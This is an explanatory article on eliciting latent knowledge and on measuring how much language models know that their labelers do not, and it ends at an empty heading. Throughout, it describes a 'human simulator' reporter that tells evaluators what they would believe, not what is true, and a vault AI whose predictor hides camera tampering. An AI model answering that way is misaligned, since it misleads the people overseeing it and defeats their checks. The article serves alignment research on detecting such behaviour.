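# How much language models know that their human labelers do not

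## Two ways a trained model can answer, and why labelers matter

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are neural networks that predict how a text continues. Developers train these models in two stages, first on an enormous body of existing writing and then partly on the judgments of labelers, the people who write, compare and grade answers. Labelers can reward an answer for being true only if they recognise that it is true. When they can't tell, their grades push the model towards whatever answer they find convincing.

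How often a truthful model and one that merely repeats its labelers' opinions give different answers depends on how much models know that their labelers do not. Researchers need some estimate of that amount to test whether a training method makes a model truthful. If it is close to zero, both kinds of model give the same answers, so comparing answers can't tell them apart.

### The two stages of training

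In the first stage, pretraining, the network receives a passage of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). An algorithm called gradient descent then adjusts the network's internal numbers so that it would give the actual next token a slightly higher probability. No person grades the predictions, because the text itself contains the right answer.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts the model's training text at more than 10 trillion tokens, the highest bracket on the form, and lists research, patent and legal repositories among the sites the company's crawler visited. Someone reading 250 words a minute without a break would need more than 50,000 years to read that much. A network that predicts such text well has learned a good deal of medicine, law and physics, so it can know things that a given labeler does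 not.

A pretrained network only continues text. Given a question, it may produce more questions, because many web pages contain lists of questions. Labelers help with the second stage, post-training, which turns the network into an assistant. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the company's crowd workers as selecting preferred answers, evaluating safety and trying to make the model misbehave (adversarial testing).

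In preference selection, a labeler sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer a labeler would prefer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. This process increases predicted approval, which tracks truth only as well as the labelers' approval does. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, lists this kind of preference data as part of that model's training text.

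Some post-training doesn't need a person to judge the model's answers. For example, a computer can run a piece of code and check the result, as 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language report on the training-data trade, explains. No comparable test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write tests that consist of a sample request, an ideal response, and a detailed list of what makes the response ideal. These lists still depend on human judgment, but a person makes that judgment once, in advance, and it is then applied many times. Neither company's training summary gives the share of post-training that relies on people rather than automatic checks.

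### Who the labelers are

The people doing this work have changed a good deal in four years. For an influential 2022 study, Anthropic mainly hired US-based workers on MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and later others on the freelancing site Upwork. According to the survey *Decoding Alignment* (2025), the company picked the most prolific workers and did not filter them by agreement or any other direct measure of label quality. More than 70% had an undergraduate or master's degree, but nobody had matched their degrees to the questions.

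By late 2026 the matching had become a business of its own. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*, citing Bloomberg, reports that recruiters advertise up to $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney and $170 for a specialist in condensed matter physics, and that experts make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British data-work platform. OpenAI says it worked with "experienced professionals" to create examples of real knowledge work for GPT-6 Astra. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor, one of the larger intermediaries, pays 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day, or more than $130 each on average.

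AI training platforms still use cheaper labor. Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026), drawing on an essay by the Yale researcher Julián Posada, compares the maximum hourly rates advertised on Scale AI's Outlier platform: $180 for doctors in the United States, $12.50 for work in Swahili in Tanzania and $7.50 for work in Tagalog in the Philippines. A cardiologist on the platform devises difficult heart cases, reviews an AI's reports on them and ranks the system's responses. A high rate shows that a platform wants a credential, but it doesn't show that the person holding it grades accurately.

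A labeler's working conditions matter as much as their credentials. In Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, a communications specialist who worked for a leading AI lab through one of these platforms says that the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task soon after she started, and withheld pay for tasks that ran over. A cardiologist with four minutes and no reference works will miss errors that the same cardiologist would catch in an afternoon with a library. "Labeler" here therefore means a person together with the time and tools they are allowed.

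### The vault, the diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives the standard statement of what can go wrong. The report, from the Alignment Research Center, an organisation that works on the theory of AI alignment, describes an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. The building has too many sensors and actuators for its owner to operate, so an AI system operates them. The owner watches the room through a camera.

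The core of the system is a predictor. It takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that the camera would record if the vault carried out those actions. People look at examples of predicted footage and judge whether the outcome is good. A second model learns to predict their judgments, and a search procedure looks through many action sequences for one whose predicted footage people would judge to be good. People judge only the result, so they never have to understand the actions.

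The search ranks action sequences only by how the footage looks to a person, which is convenient but also a weakness. A sequence can lead to footage of a diamond on its pedestal because the diamond is safe, or because someone has swapped it for a fake or tampered with the camera. The search ranks both kinds of sequence equally.

Yet to predict correctly what a tampered camera will show, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its internal computation, since the picture no longer matches the room. Christiano and colleagues call such information latent knowledge, meaning that the model uses it to make predictions but does not include it in the output. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a model to report it. Adding cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues doubt that this would work against a sufficiently sophisticated plan.

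It is unclear what it means for a network to "know" something, so the report counts a bad answer as a failure of elicitation only if the model understands the question, the answer is plainly wrong about something concrete, and the model knows the answer is wrong. The clearest sign that the model knows this is that it correctly predicts the consequences of an event while denying that the event took place. The problem excludes borderline cases, such as whether some minor interference really amounts to "tampering".

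### Direct translator and human simulator

The obvious remedy is to ask the model. Christiano and colleagues add a second output to the predictor, called the reporter, which shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" In a language model, the reporter can be any part of the model, or any trained behaviour, that answers questions about what the model knows.

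The reporter needs training too, and people can supply correct answers only when they can tell what happened. So the developers train it on easy situations, such as those where a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious, and hope it will keep answering honestly in hard ones. This training could produce two quite different reporters.

To describe them, the report assumes that the predictor and the person each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which each variable's probability depends on others. The two nets can contain different variables. The predictor's net might record what occupies each point in space, while the person's has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack".

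- The *direct translator* takes the predictor's finished picture of the situation and converts it into the person's terms. It finds the diamond among the points in space, checks which of the person's categories that location falls under, and answers accordingly. It states what the model itself takes to be true.
- The *human simulator* takes only the footage and the action sequence from the predictor. It then works out what a person who saw them would infer, and gives that as its answer. It states what the labeler would conclude.

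In the report's own contrast, the first gives what the human should believe and the second what the human would believe.

*ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center's follow-up to the 2021 report, describes a thief who takes the diamond while raising a screen in front of the camera. The screen plays a film of the room with the diamond still in it, and it goes up faster with each attempt. On the ninth attempt, the easy case, the camera still catches the screen moving, but on the tenth, the hard case, the screen goes up entirely between two frames. The table also includes an uneventful day for comparison.

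| Situation | What the footage shows | What the labeler concludes | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No robbery | The diamond, throughout | It is there | Yes | Yes |
| Ninth attempt | A screen going up, then the diamond | Someone has stolen it | No | No |
| Tenth attempt | The diamond, throughout | It is there | No | Yes |

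In the first two situations the labeler can see what happened, and the reporters agree. Almost nothing changes in the room between the ninth attempt and the tenth, so the direct translator's answer stays the same. The human simulator's answer flips because the footage now matches the footage from the uneventful day, and a person watching it would reach the same conclusion as on that day. The reporters also disagree when the labeler doesn't know what happened, rather than being fooled. If a person would answer "I can't tell", the simulator gives that answer too, while the translator still answers the question.

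If every training example resembles the first two rows, both reporters answer every question correctly and get identical scores, so the labels don't push gradient descent toward either one. If a labeler makes a mistake, training favors the simulator, which reproduces the mistake, over the translator, which loses points for being right. This doesn't show that real training produces simulators. Christiano and colleagues deliberately consider the worst case, and they allow that direct translation may be more natural for a network to learn. They claim that good performance on easy questions can't show which reporter a network has learned.

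### Which human, and which model

Labels from someone who knows more than the observer would distinguish the direct translator from a reporter that simulates the observer. In one proposal from the 2021 report, a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool an observer, and then labels the footage. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses. The operator exploits number 9, but the observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer gives the wrong answer, while the direct translator gives the right one.

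The report replies that training could then produce a simulator of a better human, one who checks all hundred weaknesses. That reporter would match the operator's labels and would fail only on an attack that relies on physics no human understands. So whether a case is hard depends on the labeler, and more knowledge, more time or better tools can make a hard case easy. It also depends on the model. If the operator's trick deceives the predictor as well, the direct translator passes on the predictor's error and gives the same wrong answer as the simulator. The translator can be right where the simulator is wrong only if the model is right about something the labeler gets wrong.

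The same distinction applies to chatbots, where the labeler sees a written answer instead of camera footage. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) restates it for current language models, which may have internal features that track the truth while training shapes their output to suit what an evaluator can observe. For example, a model might be asked whether a mathematical proof is valid. If the proof contains an addition error, a labeler who knows school mathematics spots it, and both kinds of reporter answer "no". If the flaw is a subtle gap on the ninth page of an argument that the labeler finds persuasive but cannot follow, and the model has found the gap, a direct translator answers "no" and a human simulator answers "yes". If the labeler were a specialist with a week to check the proof, the two reporters might well agree again.

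How much this matters in practice depends on how many cases there are in which the models now in use know something that the people who label for them do not. The 2021 report did not need to count such cases because its vault was imaginary.

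## What the knowledge gap is and how to measure it

The *knowledge gap* is the set of questions that a model gets right and its labelers get wrong. To measure it, a researcher must first choose the model, the questions and the labelers, including how much time and which tools the labelers have. For example, a model might have a large gap over a schoolteacher on questions about tax law and almost none over a tax lawyer.

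### The four-way table

Questions with two possible answers, such as "Is this proof valid?", are the simplest to count. An experimenter collects the model's and the labeler's answers to each question, then marks both against an *answer key*, a record of correct answers that does not depend on these labelers. Each question then falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the model, the labeler, both or neither answered correctly.

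| | Labeler right | Labeler wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Model right** | a | b |
| **Model wrong** | c | d |

If there are N questions, the model's accuracy is (a + b)/N and the labelers' accuracy is (a + c)/N. The difference, (b − c)/N, is the *net gap*, while the knowledge gap is b.

The table also gives the number of *discriminating questions*, those on which the direct translator and the human simulator would answer differently. The translator gives the model's answer and the simulator gives the labeler's, so they differ on the b + c questions where the model and the labeler disagree. In cell c, the translator repeats the model's mistake and the simulator gives the right answer. In cell d, both are wrong, and because there are only two possible answers, they give the same one. With three or more possible answers, they can give different wrong answers, so b + c is a minimum.

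Suppose that on 1,000 questions, only the model is right on 30 (b = 30) and only the labelers are right on 10 (c = 10). The net gap is 20 questions, or 2 percentage points. The discriminating questions number 40, and the two reporters give identical answers on the other 960. If the model and the labelers are both right on 900 of those (a = 900) and both wrong on 60 (d = 60), the model scores 93% and the labelers score 91%.

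Those two scores alone would not be enough to reconstruct the table. The labelers miss 90 questions and the model misses 70, so b could be anything from 20 to 90, with c always 20 lower. The number of discriminating questions could be as low as 20 or as high as 160. If the model and the labelers instead both score 80%, they may miss the same 200 questions or two sets of 200 with no overlap. The net gap is zero either way, but the number of discriminating questions is 0 in the first case and 400 in the second.

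*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic's Sonnet model with committees of three paid raters on 3,957 items from tasks that included spotting deception and unsafe actions by AI agents. Sonnet scored 65.3% and the committees 62.5%, but the two often erred on different items. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) made a smaller comparison between a pair of specially trained models and the majority vote of 48 experts on 89 pitches for management research.

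| | Both right (a) | Only model right (b) | Only people right (c) | Both wrong (d) | Net gap (b − c) | Discriminating (b + c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 90.0% | 3.0% | 1.0% | 6.0% | 2.0 points | 4.0% |
| Safety tasks | 49.8% | 15.5% | 12.7% | 22.0% | 2.8 points | 28.2% |
| Research pitches | 27.0% | 36.0% | 14.6% | 22.5% | 21.3 points | 50.6% |

The safety tasks have nearly the same net gap as the worked example but seven times the share of discriminating questions. Shi and colleagues deliberately chose tasks on which both people and models make mistakes, and kept only datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%, so that share isn't typical of what models do.

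On two-answer questions, errors in the answer key can change the net gap but not b + c, which an experimenter can find by counting disagreements. The key is needed only to determine which side was right, so an error on a disputed question moves it from b to c or back. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, which describes a set of short factual questions, estimates that about 3% of them are faulty, for example because they are ambiguous or because websites conflict. At that rate, 1,000 questions contain about 30 faulty ones. If 10 of those were in cell b of the worked example but belonged in cell c, correcting them would leave 20 questions in each cell and a net gap of zero.

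### Finding an answer and judging one

Someone who can't find the factors of 8,633 can still check that 89 × 97 makes 8,633. Labelers do a lot of checking, since they compare and grade answers that a model wrote. A benchmark that has people and models each solve problems from scratch can therefore be a misleading measure of what labelers would miss.

In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) tested how well nine models and 195 US adults solved mathematics problems and graded solutions. They created flawed solutions by spoiling the reasoning in correct ones while keeping the final answer right. To do this, they shuffled the steps, deleted an essential one, removed a premise from the problem, or substituted a circular argument. A grade counted as correct if it gave full marks to a sound solution or less than full marks to a flawed one.

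| Task | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Solving the problem | 80.8% | 94.7% or more |
| Grading a sound solution | 83.1% | 90.5% or more |
| Grading bad reasoning with a wrong answer | 80.3% | 97.4% or more |
| Grading bad reasoning with a right answer | 74.5% | 25.2% to 83.4% |

Every model beat the people at solving problems, but most did worse than them at the last task. The comparison somewhat favors the people, because they worked only on an easier subset of the problems. Even so, changing the task while keeping the same kind of material reversed the sign of the net gap for most models.

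One spoiled solution was for a problem about a collector with 60 toy vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. It cited a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" as requiring 20 trucks, without deriving anything. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks and credited it with an equation it did not contain. Sun and colleagues found that models often solve the problem themselves and then check whether the answers match. In models whose internals they could edit, the researchers replaced the activations (internal signals) produced by a right final answer with those produced by a wrong one, and the models reversed their verdicts in a substantial share of cases.

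In other settings, models judge better than they solve. On very hard mathematics, *Hard2Verify* (2025) reports that three leading models each checked the steps of their own solutions more accurately than they had produced them. Those solutions weren't designed to pair a right answer with a bad argument, which may explain why the result differs from settings where models solve better than they judge. Since solving scores don't predict judging scores in either direction, an experimenter has to give the model and the labelers the same judging task to measure the knowledge gap.

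### One labeler, a pool of labelers, and everyone

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and paid raters on 952 questions about general knowledge, long documents and deception. Individual raters averaged 43.5%, a majority vote of about three raters scored 49.9%, and the model scored 68.9%. The model's net lead was 25 points over individual raters and 19 over the majority vote. On one 60-question test of spotting deception, the model beat individual raters by 81.7% to 77.8%, but the majority vote got one more question right than the model.

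Even when each training label comes from one person, a majority vote of raters is closer to a simulator's answers than an individual rater's labels are, because a simulator can copy only mistakes that it can predict. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systematic mistakes, which a model can learn, from noisy ones, which it can't. If a tired labeler clicks the wrong button at random on one question in ten, the best prediction of their answer is still the one they usually give, so a good simulator would ignore the slips. Counting disagreements with individual raters therefore overstates the number of discriminating questions. A majority vote reduces this error by removing many of the slips.

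Comparing a model with all of humanity gives a much smaller gap, because somebody already knows the answer to most test questions. Experimenters can therefore ask an expert to write the answer key for questions that ordinary labelers miss. If nobody knows the answer, the key has to come from somewhere else, such as a later event or a computer check.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes another comparison group, a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. This sample is suited to testing whether AI has reached human level in general, but it poorly represents a company's labelers, who may all be cardiologists or all low-paid workers in one country.

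### Time, tools and AI help

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how long they had, and whether they could use the internet or other tools. These details can greatly change a result. The people who set the human scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, had eight hours per task and access to AI tools. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) warns that their scores may overstate what people can do unaided.

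AI help also changes which questions people get wrong. In one arm of the study by Shi and colleagues, raters chose an answer after Sonnet showed them up to three candidates, each with a short rationale. Their overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%. But it fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the questions that Sonnet got wrong when working alone, and rose on the questions that Sonnet got right. The net gap in the four-way table therefore rises slightly, from 2.8 to 3.6 points, and the share of discriminating questions falls from 28% to about 18%. Shi and colleagues caution that this comparison does not establish cause. If the pattern is real, labelers who rely on a model come to share its mistakes, which makes their answers less useful for telling the two reporters apart.

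Measurements of the gap should also state the conditions under which the model was tested. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's abilities is only a claim about one test configuration if it omits how the tester drew them out. With web search and a long time to reason, a model may answer questions that it fails when it must reply at once.

### Seeing more and inferring better

A model can be right where a labeler is wrong because it has information that the labeler lacks, or because it draws better conclusions from the same information. Friedl and colleagues illustrate the difference with a telescope and a drone.

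Astronomers had inferred Neptune's existence and approximate position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. In September 1846 Johann Galle observed it through a telescope and corrected the calculated position by one degree. He knew more than his colleagues because he had an observation they lacked. In the other example, a drone sends its operator all its camera pictures and all its readings from LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The drone's AI can interpret the raw LiDAR points but the operator can't, so the AI makes better estimates of the size and shape of nearby objects even though both have the same data.

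Friedl and colleagues formalise this with a diagram of causes and decisions. A variable is *observable* for someone if it feeds directly into their decision, and *latent* for them otherwise. The telescope gives Galle an extra input. The drone's AI has no extra input, and the true shapes of the objects are latent for both it and the operator. But the AI has a better model of how shapes produce readings. In "eliciting latent knowledge", "latent" means latent for the person asking, whether or not the model can observe the thing directly.

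The imaginary vault resembles the drone, because the people who label the footage see the same video and action sequence as the predictor. An experimenter can separate the two sources of a gap by giving labelers every input the model received and testing them again. Whatever remains in cell b comes from better inference. Facts that a model memorised in pretraining are harder to classify, because the source document is not among its inputs when it answers. But giving the labeler that document would close the gap, so in practice such facts belong with the telescope.

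### When a model counts as knowing something

The four-way table treats a right answer as knowledge, but a model can guess correctly by luck or answer wrongly despite having stored the relevant information. Christiano and colleagues give a stricter, informal list of features that together would be strong evidence of knowledge.

The list includes the conditions already described (a concrete question that the model understands and a plainly wrong answer). It also requires the person to roughly understand how the thing in question affects what they observe.

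The remaining features concern how the model works. One is that the diamond's location matters to the predictions that training rewards. Another is that something in the model's internal computation reliably tracks the location and improves those predictions. The last is that, in the case at hand, the predictions fit the actual world, in which the diamond is gone, much better than they would fit a world in which it was still there. Christiano and colleagues do not treat these features as necessary conditions, and they do not know how to test for them in general. An ordinary test score does not measure internal computation, and it can overstate or understate what the model knows.

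#### Why a score can understate knowledge

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They say a model *encodes* a fact if it usually reproduces the fact when given the passage that leads up to it. It *knows* the fact if, without the passage, it usually answers correctly across four questions, two in each direction ("Where did Oasis play their first gig?" and "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?").

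GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26–34% of the facts when they answered without reasoning, and 11–12% when they reasoned first. Rare facts were especially hard to recall. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from little-read pages but could directly recall only 63.3% of those it had encoded. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) suggests that reasoning helps even with simple facts because it gives the model more computation before it answers, and because writing down related facts makes the right one easier to retrieve.

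In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for knowledge that a model has but does not express in its output. For each question, they paired every correct answer with every plausible wrong one, and defined the model's knowledge as the share of pairs in which a scoring method ranked the correct answer higher. For example, 2 correct phrasings and 6 wrong answers make 12 pairs, so a method that ranks 9 of them correctly scores 0.75. They compared scores based on the model's output probabilities with scores from a simple classifier they trained on its internal activations.

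In three small models from 2024, the internal score was higher by an average of 40% in relative terms, and by 14% to 57% in individual models. On 9% of questions, the classifier ranked the right answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

A good elicitation method could therefore enlarge the gap without teaching the model anything new. Suppose the model in the worked example has stored the right answer to half of the questions it misses (30 of the 60 in cell d and 5 of the 10 in cell c). If it could state all of those answers, b would rise from 30 to 60 and c would fall to 5. The net gap would grow from 20 questions to 55, and the number of discriminating questions would rise from 40 to 65.

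#### Why a score can overstate knowledge

A model's training data may also have included the test, a problem known as contamination. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) searched the web for 513 questions from MMLU, a public multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They flagged 13.8% of the questions because the search results contained both the correct answer and a good part of the question's wording.

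GPT-4o then rewrote 100 questions so that each described its subject indirectly instead of naming it. Average accuracy across six models fell from 61.5% to 54.5%, and by almost 20 points in law and ethics. In another test, the models saw questions with one wrong option hidden and reproduced that option's exact wording 14.2% of the time on average.

These results make some memorisation likely, but they don't show how much it inflates scores. An indirect description adds a step to the question, and no people took the reworded version, so we can't tell how much harder it was. GPT-4o, which wrote the new versions, was the only model whose accuracy did not fall. Reddy and Karmakar also estimate that contamination adds about 4 points to MMLU scores, but they calculated this by multiplying accuracy by the contamination rate and a fixed factor of 0.4, rather than measuring it. The six models are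 also well behind those of late 2026.

If the model has memorised the answer to a question and the labeler gets it wrong, the question still belongs in cell b, but an experimenter can learn little from it about other questions on the same subject. Questions written after the model's training ended avoid this problem.

### Three test cases

Some facts are obscure, but anyone can look them up. Most labelers working from memory would not know where Oasis first played, so a model that does would have a knowledge gap over them. With a search engine and a few minutes, most labelers would find the answer, and the question would move from cell b to cell a. When a third trainer answered 1,000 of OpenAI's SimpleQA questions, 94.4% of the answers matched the ones already agreed, and half of the mismatches came from faults in the questions. If a platform cuts the time allowed per task, such a question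 can move back to cell b.

The knowledge gap has to be measured question by question, even within a single piece of work. Suppose a model writes a proof that a proof-checking program accepts, but no mathematician has worked through it yet. A labeler who can see the program's verdict can correctly say whether the theorem is true, so there is no gap on that question. But the same labeler has no idea whether the proof's central idea would also solve a related problem, and the program doesn't check that. The proof doesn't show that the model could answer this second question either, since the model may have found the steps by trial and error.

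When the task is to guess an author's sex from their prose, the model and the labeler read the same text, so any gap comes from better inference. Suppose the model is right 80% of the time and labelers 65%, and their errors are unrelated. Then b is 28%, c is 13% and the net gap is 15 points. The model is better at the task, but we can hardly say it knows the sex of any particular author, and the labelers are right in almost a third of the disagreements. Friedl and colleagues define an honest answer as the one the model considers most probable, so a direct translator would still state the model's guess. The experimenter doesn't need an expert in prose style to make the answer key, because they can ask the authors.

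## What a small gap does to an experiment

When a model knows little that its labelers do not, good answers are almost no evidence about which reporter it has learned. The argument has three steps:

1. A direct translator and a human simulator give different answers only to discriminating questions.
2. If the model and its labelers are right and wrong about nearly the same questions, few questions are discriminating.
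3. An answer that both reporters would give is no evidence for either, so most of a test's questions don't help to tell them apart.

In the worked example of 1,000 questions, the direct translator scores 93% and the human simulator scores 91%. A developer who concludes from a 93% score that a reporter is honest would have found the simulator's 91% almost as convincing.

Even when the knowledge gap is small, there can in principle be many discriminating questions. A model much weaker than its labelers knows little that they don't, but they are right about many things it gets wrong, and the two reporters should differ on all of those questions. In practice, a model that can't find a bug usually can't predict that an engineer will find it, so a real simulator would often be wrong there too. If the model could predict the engineer's verdict, it would have a good reason to revise its own answer.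 Experimenters therefore have to rely mainly on questions that the model gets right and the labelers get wrong.

### Training data and test questions

The gap in the training data affects which reporter a model learns, and whether an experimenter can identify that reporter depends partly on the gap in the test. The two gaps can differ because developers choose the training and test questions separately.

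| | Few discriminating questions in the test | Many discriminating questions in the test |
|---|---|---|
| **Few in the training data** | The labels hardly favor either reporter, and the experimenter can't tell which one the model learned | The labels hardly favor either reporter, but the experimenter can tell which one the model learned |
| **Many in the training data** | The labelers' mistakes favor the simulator, and the experimenter can't see the result | The labelers' mistakes favor the simulator, and the experimenter can see the result |

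To find out what a network learns when the labels leave the choice open, researchers should train it on easy questions and test it on hard ones. Developers run the greatest risk when they train and test on easy questions but users ask hard ones. Suppose a company trains and tests a medical model on textbook cases that general practitioners have checked, and hospitals then use it for rare diseases. The two reporters' answers would not differ noticeably until patients' treatment depended on them.

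### Two theorems about labels

Friedl and colleagues prove one theorem about labelers who make mistakes during training and another about labelers who make none. They illustrate both with a model that learns to judge whether code is correct. A human engineer labels the training snippets, and the model gets 1 point when its answer matches the engineer's label and 0 otherwise. Later, the model must judge snippets with flaws too subtle for the engineer to detect.

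Suppose the engineer always approves code that contains an integer overflow (a number too large for the memory set aside for it), and that 50 of 10,000 training snippets have this bug. A model that reports the overflows and makes no other errors scores 9,950, while one that predicts what the engineer will say scores 10,000.

Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes *learnable* mistakes during training, every model that earns the maximum reward is an "evaluation simulator", their name for a human simulator whose evaluator need not be a person. A mistake is learnable if the model's best guess about the truth differs from its best guess about the evaluator's verdict.

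Now suppose the engineer labels every training snippet correctly but would miss some of the subtler failures later. Reporting the truth and predicting the engineer both get a perfect score in training. The second theorem is that training may then produce the simulator, even though no training label was wrong.

Both theorems concern single best guesses about facts. They also assume that the developers and the model use the same concepts, so they do not cover the case where nothing in the model's representation of the world corresponds to "diamond". Each theorem also has its own conditions.

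- **Mistaken labels.** The model must earn the maximum possible reward. Real training falls short of this, and 50 labels in 10,000 may be too few to change what a network learns. The model's answers must not alter the thing it is asked about, and no single way of answering can be best in every environment. These conditions let Friedl and colleagues use an earlier result, that a sufficiently capable model must have learned how its environment works, to conclude that it doesn't believe the answer it gives.
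- **Flawless labels.** The evaluator must be fallible somewhere outside the training data. The training procedure must also be indifferent, meaning that, for all the developers know, it could produce any model that performs optimally in training. This condition does most of the work. The theorem establishes that flawless labels don't rule out a simulator, but it gives no estimate of how likely one is.

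The reward also constrains only what the model does in training. A model that is honest about everything except integer overflows would earn the same 10,000 points as one that always imitates the engineer, but only the honest one would report the next kind of bug that the engineer overlooks.

If gradient descent has some natural tendency to find the direct translator, Christiano and colleagues expect that tendency to survive a few labeling mistakes. They think a network that needed only 10,000 examples to learn direct translation could tolerate any error rate well below 1 in 10,000. The labelers in the worked example make mistakes that the model could catch on 30 of every 1,000 questions, which is 300 times that rate.

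Christiano and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the damage. Developers could penalize an answer only when a person is confident that an alternative is better. They could train an AI critic to point out how the labeler might be wrong. They could also find the few labels that most influence the reporter, and recheck or discard them.

### How many questions a test needs

A perfect simulator would give the same answers as the labelers, so an experimenter can compare a trained reporter with the labelers themselves instead of building a simulator. The experimenter can give both the same questions and mark their answers against the answer key. In the worked example, a direct translator would get 20 more questions right than the labelers.

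To see whether luck could explain this lead, we can ignore the 960 questions on which the reporter and the labelers agree. On the other 40, the reporter is right 30 times and the labelers 10 times, a difference of 20. If each question were equally likely to go either way, the typical difference would be about √40, or 6.3. The observed difference is about 3.2 times that, and luck would produce a difference at least that large about once in 450 experiments.

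Statisticians call this McNemar's test. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, used it to compare different instructions to an AI grader, because the grader scored the same answers under each set of instructions. Pairing the answers makes a large difference here. If the experimenter treated 93% and 91% as scores on two unrelated sets of 1,000 questions, the gap would be only 1.6 standard errors from zero, too weak to rule out luck.

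With 200 questions in the same proportions, the reporter is right and the labelers wrong on 6 questions, and the reverse happens on 2. The test statistic is (6 − 2)/√(6 + 2) ≈ 1.4. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 29% of the time, so the reporter fails this test even though it passes the larger one.

The next table shows about how many questions an experiment needs for an 80% chance of detecting the translator's lead at the conventional 5% significance level.

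| Only the model right, per 1,000 | Only the labelers right, per 1,000 | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 780 |
| 30 | 20 | 3,900 |
| 30 | 25 | 17,300 |
| 3 | 1 | 7,800 |

When both kinds of disagreement become ten times rarer, the experimenter needs ten times as many questions. If a specialist took an hour to determine each correct answer, 7,800 questions would take almost four years of full-time work. The experimenter can avoid most of that work by finding a subject on which the labelers are often wrong.

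A reporter that is more accurate than individual labelers may still be a simulator, since a simulator doesn't copy their random slips. If 20 of the labelers' 90 mistakes were slips, the simulator would score 93%, the same as the translator. The experimenter should therefore compare the reporter with a majority vote of the labelers.

### When the answer key repeats the labelers' mistakes

The people who write an answer key may have read the same textbooks as the labelers and share some of their false beliefs. Each time the key contains the labelers' mistake on a question that only the model gets right, that question moves from b to c and the translator's lead falls by two. With *s* such mistakes, the measured lead is b − c − 2s.

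With b = 30, c = 10 and s = 10, the lead is 30 − 10 − 20 = 0. Four repeated mistakes reduce it to 12 questions, which gives a test statistic of 12/√40 ≈ 1.9, slightly below the usual threshold of 1.96. If the key repeats more than ten mistakes, the simulator scores higher, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that it is the more truthful reporter.

Random errors in the key do much less harm. If ten errors were spread at random over the 1,000 questions, fewer than one, on average, would fall on a discriminating question. The key can also have the opposite bias if experts prepare it with help from the model under test, because they may copy some of its mistakes. Each mistake copied on a question that only the labelers got right adds two to the translator's lead.

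Automatic grading can introduce a similar bias. Valjakka and colleagues had a person check 900 answers that three small open models gave to questions from public datasets, then compared that person's verdicts with those of automatic graders. A second person checked 300 of the answers and agreed with the first much more closely than the automatic graders did. Many of the automatic graders compared each answer with a short reference answer and marked it wrong if it added true information that the reference lacked. A model that knows more than whoever wrote the reference would lose marks this way. For most combinations of AI grader and model, the problem shrank when the grader was told to judge whether the answer was factually correct instead of whether the reference supported it.

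### Could confidence reveal the difference?

The translator and the simulator can give the same answer with different degrees of confidence. Suppose a model assigns a 99% probability to a proof being valid and the labeler assigns 70%. Both reporters answer "yes", but if asked for a probability, the translator gives 99% and the simulator gives 70%. Friedl and colleagues' theorems do not cover reported probabilities, so asking for them could still separate the two reporters on a test with few discriminating questions.

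The test for a translator is whether the reporter assigns lower confidence to the answers that turn out to be wrong. High confidence alone isn't enough, since a simulator could also learn to exaggerate its confidence. Suppose the labelers are 85% sure of each of the 960 answers they share with the model in the worked example, while the reporter assigns 95% confidence to the 900 right ones and only 60% to the 60 wrong ones. That reporter has information the labelers lack, even though its answers never differ from theirs.

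This is a good reason to collect probabilities, but doing so only reveals a knowledge gap that yes-or-no answers had hidden. If the model's probabilities also match the labelers', the original problem returns. Confidence is also hard to train on difficult questions. Friedl and colleagues note that the standard scoring rules for probabilities require the true outcome, which the labelers don't know.

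### Could internal computation reveal it?

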